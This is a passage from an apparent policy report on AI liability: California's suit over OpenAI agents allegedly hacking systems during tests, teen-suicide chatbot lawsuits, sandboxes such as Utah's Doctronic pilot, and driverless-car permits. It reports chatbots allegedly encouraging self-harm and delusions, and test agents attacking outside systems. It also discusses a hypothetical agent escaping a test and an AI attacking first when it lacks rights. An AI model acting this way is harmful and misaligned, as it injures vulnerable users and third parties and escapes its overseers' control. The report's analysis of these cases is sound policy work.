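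OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

The point about other developers is partly right. Anthropic and Meta had incidents too, and Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But a risk the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee, which helps the state's case. The earlier warnings are OpenAI's biggest problem. If its staff saw suspicious activity in June and let the tests continue, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the July attack was a complete surprise.

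#### Why the state used general law

The complaint's first page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute as legal grounds, not SB 53. California has also requested penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, rather than SB 53's $1 million penalty. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. Press accounts of the suit don't mention this argument.

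The choice has advantages for the state. Neither of the laws it used requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and both apply to what a company does while testing a model, even if the company never releases the model. They also allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only a fine against a developer that breaks its framework. The lawsuit may also force OpenAI to produce documents that the state did not get through its subpoenas.

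General law also has drawbacks. It contains no standard for how securely a developer must test a model that can hack, so a judge will have to work one out from the evidence of experts who disagree. That could take years, and OpenAI will have trained several more generations of models by then. Other developers will not know what the law requires of them until the case ends, and they may learn little even then if it settles.

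California could bring the case only because SB 53 left the older laws in place. A clause in SB 53 adds the act's duties to those under other laws and preserves existing remedies. If the legislature had instead made compliance with SB 53 a complete defence, OpenAI could have argued that it had published a framework and had no reportable incident.

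## Families' lawsuits over chatbots, and what liability can and cannot do

Families began suing AI developers before California did, and they also relied on laws much older than AI. Parents who lost teenage sons brought two of these cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which show how such laws apply to a chatbot. Neither case has produced a verdict, but *Garcia* led to an important ruling, and both companies have since changed their products.

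### What a family has to prove

Most of these lawsuits claim both negligence and strict product liability. A developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, even if someone was hurt, but it can still owe damages under strict liability if its product was defective. Failure to warn can be part of either claim.

| Claim | What the family must prove | What matters about the model |
|---|---|---|
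| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm | What the company knew, and which tests it ran or skipped |
| Defective design | The design was defective and caused the harm | Which features made it dangerous, and whether a safer design was feasible |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the harm | What testing and complaints had revealed |

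The rules for design claims vary by state. In California, a family can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, it can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof this way helps families, because the company holds most of the evidence about how its model works. Families still have to prove causation, which is difficult when the person who died was already unwell.

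### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, says that he became attached to one of the characters and withdrew from his usual life, and that his therapist did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with the chatbot. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

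In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). She took Garcia's allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, so the ruling did not decide what caused Setzer's death.

The defendants' broadest argument was that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment protects and users have a right to receive. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. The criticism is partly fair, because Conway mainly faulted the defendants for not developing their comparisons with video games and social media. Another court could easily disagree with her if given better arguments.

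Character Technologies also argued that its app was a service, not a product. Conway held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could therefore pursue claims that the app did not check ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. This distinction is easier to apply to a missing age check than to a chatbot's personality, because the same training produces both a chatbot's manner and its words.

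In response to the negligence claim, the company argued that it had no special relationship with Setzer that would oblige it to prevent his suicide. Conway found no legal authority for treating the company like a hospital with a patient in its custody. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions, and she held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that test.

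The ruling also matters to developers whose models run inside other companies' products. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders first built the underlying model at Google, that Google refused to release an earlier chatbot of theirs on safety grounds, and that it later supplied the computing power Character.AI needed. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component and for aiding Character.AI's wrongdoing. Google's internal research on the dangers of its models helped Garcia, because it suggested that Google knew about the defect. This gives developers a reason not to study risks, since doing so creates evidence that they knew about them. But a developer that avoids looking for risks may be negligent for that reason.

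The case never reached trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed "in principle" to settle several lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The founders were also part of the settlement, and the defendants settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

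A settlement compensates a family without establishing what the law requires. Conway's ruling is still useful to other families, but it does not bind other courts. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned in 2025 that early wins like this might offer false hope. He also raised the opposite possibility, that lawyers might destroy the AI industry. That now looks far-fetched for companies worth more than a trillion dollars, though a small chatbot company could well go under.

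### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in them. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports one of the family's strongest arguments, that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If the family can prove this, it would help to show that a safer design was feasible.

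Another family made a similar argument in October 2026. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February after stopping her medication, allegedly on a schedule ChatGPT had drawn up. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a limit users cannot override, but give less weight to guidance against regulated medical advice. The comparison is effective, although software may recognise copied text much more easily than a dangerous conversation that develops over several weeks.

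OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in court in November 2025. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company offered its sympathy but said that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively and that its court response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It will presumably use those facts to argue that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death.

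In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' case with eleven others in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination spares the courts from deciding the same questions twelve times, but a family whose case was further along may have to wait for the others.

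The lawyers who asked for coordination blame features found across the cases: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, flattery, and prompts that prolong conversations. More families have sued since. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four private suits filed on 14 October 2026, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the proceeding. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that day, mainly over its claims that its products were safe.

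Some lawsuits concern victims who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in state court. OpenAI tried to have the federal case thrown out because of the state one. A federal judge refused in April 2026, on the grounds that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others is partly separate from whether it encouraged self-harm (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and victims' families are also suing OpenAI, which asked a court in November 2026 to dismiss their claims (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

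### Did the lawsuits make chatbots safer?

Both companies announced changes on the day they were sued, and both went further later.

| Date | Lawsuits | Safety changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI moves to block sexual conversations with minors |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI describes safeguards it hopes to improve |
| 2 September 2025 | | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
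| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | |
| 13 February 2026 | | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, a model critics called too agreeable, from its consumer app |
| 18 August 2026 | | OpenAI launches a separate ChatGPT for teenagers |

Safety features take time to build, so some of this work must have started before the lawsuits. OpenAI claimed as much in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the post that promised parental controls. But in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, it said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to share its plans earlier than intended. That is decent evidence that the deaths and the attention they received affected the timing, though it does not separate the effect of the lawsuits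 from that of the publicity.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats is stronger evidence of outside pressure, because the company gave up a core part of its product for a whole group of users. Fortune (2025) reported that the ban followed several lawsuits, but it came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling. In the six weeks before the announcement, Garcia testified to the Senate and California passed a law on companion chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed, but nobody can tell how much.

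More recent changes go further. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to the teenage version if its system estimates they are under 18. A child no longer has to admit their age to be protected, though the protection depends on an accurate estimate.

### Europe's new rules, and an American proposal

In the United States, each court still has to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm.

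The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A family in the Raines' position would therefore have less need to reconstruct how a model works. The company could still rebut these presumptions, and in most member states it could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

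The directive covers only products placed on the market after the new rules begin. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company could not use it if an AI agent hacked its systems, as OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have helped with claims like that. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore depend on each country's own law.

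In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed something similar for the United States. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design and failure to warn. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all bring claims. Families would no longer have to argue, as Garcia did, that a chatbot is a product, but they would still have to prove causation.

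### When the harm is bigger than the company

All these rules depend on the defendant being able to pay, and a judgment-proof company cannot pay in full. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than its $10 billion, so it can expect to pay at most $100 million a year. Other people bear the remaining $900 million. A $200 million precaution that halved the risk would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the company only $50 million.

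The largest developers are now worth far more than $10 billion. Anthropic, valued at around $2 trillion, could cover $100 billion on paper. But most of that value depends on what investors will pay for its shares, which would fall sharply after a catastrophe. The problem also remains acute for smaller developers with dangerous models, and for harms too large for any company to pay for.

#### Compulsory insurance

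A government could require developers to have enough insurance before they train or release powerful models. If the developer in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover, an accurately priced policy would cost at least $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would then reduce the premium by about $500 million, so the $200 million precaution would pay for itself.

This depends on insurers knowing the risk, and they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. If they charged every developer the same premium, a careful one would save nothing. They may also refuse to sell enough cover at any price, as Anthropic's warning to investors suggests. A strict mandate would then work like a ban, and private insurers would in effect license developers by deciding who may train a model.

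#### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk.

Suppose the developer above also has a 20% chance each year of a $50 million accident that reveals the same flaw. If the court added $4.5 billion in punitive damages, the company would expect to pay another $900 million a year (20% of $4.5 billion), which exactly closes the gap. The company could afford to pay because it would still be solvent at that point.

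The idea is clever, but courts would struggle to apply it. A jury would have to use one accident and conflicting expert testimony to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not occurred. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 90 times. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need new legislation, and perhaps a change in the Supreme Court's position. The proposal also does not address a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first.

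#### A shared pool

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957 and passed the Price-Anderson Act. Today the operator of a large reactor site must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion.

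AI developers could make a similar arrangement. If ten of them each promised to pay $4 billion after any member's accident, victims could draw on $40 billion instead of the $10 billion that one developer owned. Each member would also have a reason to watch the others' safety practices, and would understand those practices better than most insurers would. The pool would still leave $60 billion of the harm in the example unpaid. Sharing the cost also weakens each member's incentive to be careful, unless the one at fault pays more.

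Another drawback of the nuclear model is that the Act limits the industry's total liability to the money in the two layers, and Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. Congress meant the Act to encourage private companies to build reactors as well as to compensate victims. The Act also works alongside a strict licensing system, so the regulator can require proof of insurance before a reactor operates. American AI developers need no equivalent licence, so a regulator could not impose the same condition on them through one.

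Of the three, compulsory insurance with a pool seems the most practical, provided someone can inspect developers and charge them different premiums. Weil's proposal targets the incentive most directly but would require the most of courts.

### Could the AI be liable instead?

Developers could also avoid paying if the law treated the AI system as the wrongdoer. If an AI agent were a legal person, as a corporation is, a developer might give it $1 million and let it trade or write software independently. If the agent then caused $50 million of damage, the developer could argue that the agent alone owed the money, and victims would recover at most $1 million. Companies already limit their losses similarly by putting risky work in subsidiaries.

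The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The same year, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that this status could let people and companies shift their liability onto machines with nothing to lose.

Developers could still be liable for the actions of AI systems that were legal persons. Employees are legal persons, yet their employers are liable for much of what they do at work, and a legislature could apply the same rule to developers. There are also serious arguments for AI personhood. Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and pointed out that the law already grants personhood to non-human entities. If some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, treating them purely as property might be wrong.

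In 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued for AI rights on safety grounds. They imagine a capable AI system whose goals conflict with people's. If the system has no rights, people can switch it off or take whatever it produces, so it gains little by cooperating and may do better by attacking first. People who foresee this have reason to attack first too. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides could gain from repeated trade, and they would lose those gains by fighting. A court could also take property from an AI system that owned some.

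The argument is good for systems that have lasting goals and care about future gains. It is weaker for a system powerful enough to take what it wants without trading. Today's chatbot lawsuits raise the simpler problem of getting compensation from the companies that designed the products.

Several states have ruled out AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Conway also noted in *Garcia* that a chatbot is not a "person" with rights under the Bill of Rights. Under current law, then, a developer cannot shift liability to the model itself.

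A company sued over its chatbot might argue that the model acted on its own and that nobody at the company was responsible. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars this defence in civil cases for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Other defences remain, including disputing causation, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable and blaming someone else's conduct. The law also does not create a new right to sue. If an agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers, the hospital still has to prove its claim, but the developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously.

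## Sandboxes, safe harbours and liability shields: relief from ordinary rules

California's AB 316 took a legal defence away from AI developers, but other laws and bills exempt developers from rules that bind everyone else, usually in return for something. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority exempts a company from named rules for a limited time in exchange for supervision or data. A safe harbour shields a company from some liability if the company meets stated conditions. Utah's sandbox offers the most evidence so far on how such an exchange works for AI.

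### How Utah suspends a rule

Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company whose AI product might break a state rule. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. The agreement must state the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, what the company must tell consumers and what it must report. The office must audit the company regularly during the agreement and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and under a 2026 amendment the office can extend it twice, for a total of up to three years.

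An early agreement, signed in December 2024, covered ElizaChat, an app meant to improve the mental wellness of teenage students. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company got 30 days to correct the problem if its app had conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold. In March 2025 Utah passed general rules for mental-health chatbots, which include a small safe harbour. The National Law Review explains that a supplier has a defence against claims that it broke the law if, among other things, it keeps and follows a policy that meets the law's requirements and files that policy with the state.

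### Renewing prescriptions by software

The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a health company whose software renews prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient in Utah picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4.

Utah law allows only licensed professionals to authorise prescription renewals. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals. It also promises not to discipline the physician whose name appears on a renewal, as long as the physician relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient.

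That second promise is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which assures patients that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible are "untouched". A doctor who carelessly renews hundreds of prescriptions by hand can lose their licence, but apparently not if the software renews them under the doctor's name and Doctronic keeps to the agreement. So the waiver removes one of the penalties that make doctors careful.

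It leaves the others in place. An injured patient can still sue, and the office says companies must carry malpractice insurance for the AI or set aside their own money to cover claims. Companies also may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. Some of these terms came later. The Stanford scholar Michelle Mello thought the original contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors that injure patients, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Slides by the State of Utah list changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

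The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs. It must pass complicated cases to a physician. Doctronic's physicians approve the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before a pharmacy receives them. They check the next 1,000 afterwards, then review only random samples. The office must approve the move to the second phase.

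Every month Doctronic must tell the state how many requests its software accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also supply excerpts from a random sample of cases, and report any harm to a patient's health that it learns of.

Utah gets nothing comparable from the companies that train frontier models. Because the $4 refill service needed a waiver, the state knows more about it than about the most capable AI systems in the world. A 2026 bill, HB 286, would have made the largest of these companies publish safety plans and report incidents to the same office within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

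### What the pilot has shown

In the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it overcautious in 31% of them. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found possible ways to manipulate the system, though the office thought the system's guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

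These results are encouraging but are little evidence of what happens without a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it. The state has since started an independent review. Figures obtained by journalists and cited by Nonalgorithmic show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September 2026. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines can have passed it, so a physician has checked nearly every renewal in advance.

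The numbers are also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of 600 renewals seriously hurt anyone, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 200, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that renewed a million prescriptions a year would cause serious harm about 5,000 times a year.

### Who can object

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter saying that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and recommending its immediate suspension. They argued that someone must reassess the patient for each refill, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that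 the board's role was advisory.

The board could not stop the pilot, but its protest seems to have had some effect. The office now discusses proposals with a working group from the board and has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026, including an app for prescribing acne creams from Nolla Health, which had met the board beforehand. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. To advance to lighter review, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and escalate every case that it should, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

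Texas created a sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, which took effect in January 2026. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal one, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the waiver | The AI office and the agency that enforces the rule | The Department of Information Resources and any agency concerned | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, after the agency's review |
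| How long it lasts | 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| Who can object | The agency can refuse to sign, while professional boards advise | The agency can refuse, and it or the state's AI Council can later recommend removal | The agency can refuse, but the White House can overrule it |
| What the company reports | Monthly data, in Doctronic's case | Quarterly reports | Harmful incidents, within 72 hours |

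Cruz's SANDBOX Act differs from the Utah and Texas laws most in how it treats the agency with expertise in the subject. In Utah and Texas, a waiver cannot go ahead if the agency does nothing. Under Cruz's bill, an agency that missed the deadline would be treated as having consented, and a White House office with a small staff could reverse a refusal by, for example, the Food and Drug Administration. A company could also be exempt from the rule for ten years.

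Utah may be moving in the other direction. A draft law that the office posted in November 2026 would allow AI systems to diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful human review only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) adds that whoever controls such a system, including its developer, could face malpractice suits as a health care provider. If the legislature passes the draft, the sandbox will work much like a licence. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the sandbox a flawed playbook. Bressman has argued for licensing clinical AI, which the draft would partly achieve.

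### What happened in finance

Financial regulators have used sandboxes for longer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 and admitted companies in batches. This let the economists Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche compare companies already in the sandbox with similar ones outside it. They found that entering the sandbox increased the capital a company raised by about 15%, and its chance of raising any by about 50%. Companies that entered were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

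The study is good evidence that sandboxes help companies. It did not measure whether customers lost money, so it cannot show that sandboxes are safe. It also suggests that investors treat admission as a sign of quality. Doctronic's agreement disclaims state endorsement of the product and restricts advertising about the deal, but investors or patients may still see the deal as a sign of quality.

An American case shows how a company can leave such an arrangement when supervision becomes inconvenient. Upstart, a lending platform, uses a machine-learning model that considers applicants' education and jobs. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told the company that it did not intend to take action against it under a fair-lending law, and Upstart gave the bureau data in return. In 2019 the bureau published results from Upstart's tests, in which the model approved 27% more applicants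 than a traditional one, with interest rates 16% lower on average. In 2022 Upstart wanted to change its model faster than the bureau could review the changes, so it asked to end the arrangement and carried on lending.

Doctronic can also leave its agreement at any time, but it would then have to stop renewing prescriptions by software, because doing so is unlawful outside the sandbox. This gives the state leverage over the company. Training a frontier model is already lawful, so a frontier developer needs a waiver only if its model does something the law restricts, such as practising medicine.

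### Protection from lawsuits in return for safety work

Frontier developers have reason to want protection from lawsuits, and some legislators have proposed that instead. In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, backed by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI. Under the bill, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify developers that met their safety standards. In the bill's original form, certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by their models. The legislature did not pass the bill that year, though it did pass SB 53.

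The argument for SB 813 is that courts set standards late and vaguely, as they may in California's suit against OpenAI, while a certifier could set them in advance and update them as models change. A small developer that could never pay for a disaster might also take more care to earn a certificate than to avoid a lawsuit.

But a certified developer may have no financial reason to take more care than the certifier requires. Suppose it could spend another $20 million to prevent $60 million of expected harm. It would spend the money if it had to pay for the harm, but if the certificate protected it completely, spending the money would save it nothing. Certifiers that compete for developers' fees would also be tempted to set easy standards, much as credit-rating agencies before 2008 gave generous ratings to the banks that paid them.

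An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would have required less in return for protection. It would have shielded developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have had to publish safety and transparency reports, and would have lost the protection only if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill does not appear to have passed. Illinois did approve SB 315, which requires outside audits.

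SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for the wrong accidents. A careless developer would have owed damages for an accident that killed 50 people, but not for one that killed 150. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for a $5 billion accident, and the bill would have removed their financial reason to prevent one. The public would lose less from a shield that covered only harms too large for any company to pay for. The bill also would have shielded developers without anyone having to judge whether their published reports described adequate precautions.

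Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from June 2025, would shield developers of AI products that help professionals such as doctors and lawyers. If a developer published its model's specifications and known limitations, it would be immune from civil suits over errors, except for recklessness or worse, and the professional would remain responsible for the advice. Utah's draft law would instead protect the clinician, who would be presumed to have met the standard of care when relying on a wrong AI output if nothing could reasonably have revealed the error. The developer would get no such protection. Utah's approach seems better for safety, because only the developer can correct the model, even if a doctor can catch some of its mistakes.

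## Driverless-car permits: AI developers that already need a licence

No statute requires Alphabet to get permission before it trains Gemini, but its subsidiary Waymo needs two permits before it can charge passengers for driverless taxi rides in California. In November 2026 California used one of those permits to order Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways. The state has regulated driverless cars for more than a decade, long enough to show how officials use their licensing powers.

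### California's two permits

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the first permit. A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and heavy trucks 500,000.

The California DMV's April 2026 rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, also require a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe. Officials can bring in outside experts to review it, and can refuse a permit if they find an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. A company must apply again before it adds a new type of road or raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. SB 53, by contrast, lets a frontier developer rewrite its safety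 framework without seeking approval.

The mileage requirement is a weak test of how deadly a car is. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. A car with 100 times that death rate would still have a 94% chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone. The state therefore has to learn about the worst harms after it has issued the permit.

Companies with deployment permits must send the DMV their federal crash reports, and quarterly figures on miles driven and on cars that got stuck. Since July 2026, police officers can also issue a notice when a driverless car commits a traffic violation, and the company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, pointed out that under the earlier rules companies had to report crashes to the DMV while testing, but not once they had a commercial deployment permit.

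The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues the second permit, for carrying passengers. A company needs its DMV permit first, and a driverless service must also submit a passenger safety plan. The commission collects its own quarterly data. Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* describes reporting requirements added later, including incident reports for individual trips and collision reports within one day.

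The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit. It can act immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information or its cars pose an imminent hazard. It can also impose narrower restrictions, such as fewer cars, shorter hours or a requirement to have a person in the vehicle. The company can demand a hearing, but an immediate order stays in force meanwhile.

Approval can be slow. The CPUC (2026) approved one Waymo filing on 14 August, more than six months after Waymo submitted it and three months after it supplemented the filing. Some rules are also poorly suited to driverless cars. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, would clarify that a vehicle built without windscreen wipers or a speedometer does not need an exemption from an inspection that covers them.

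### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi business. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

Cruise spoke to three agencies the next day. By their accounts, it told none of them about the dragging:

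- The California DMV (2023) saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.
- A CPUC analyst heard by telephone that the car had stopped immediately. The commission received the full video on 19 October, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).
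- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, joined a video call in which a technical fault stopped the relevant footage from playing. Cruise sent it the full video that day, but left the dragging out of its written report and did not correct the omission in a later one.

Cruise disputed the DMV's account. It told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the department the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which was also at the meeting, backed the DMV.

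The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it received the full video. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date and automatically took away Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise then halted driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars.

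The fines were small by comparison. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld the facts. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum the commission could impose, although the commission's 2023 order had also cited a power to fine utilities up to $100,000 per offence. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and two years of closer reporting, with quarterly meetings. Cruise also admitted giving NHTSA a false record. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years if Cruise kept to the agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

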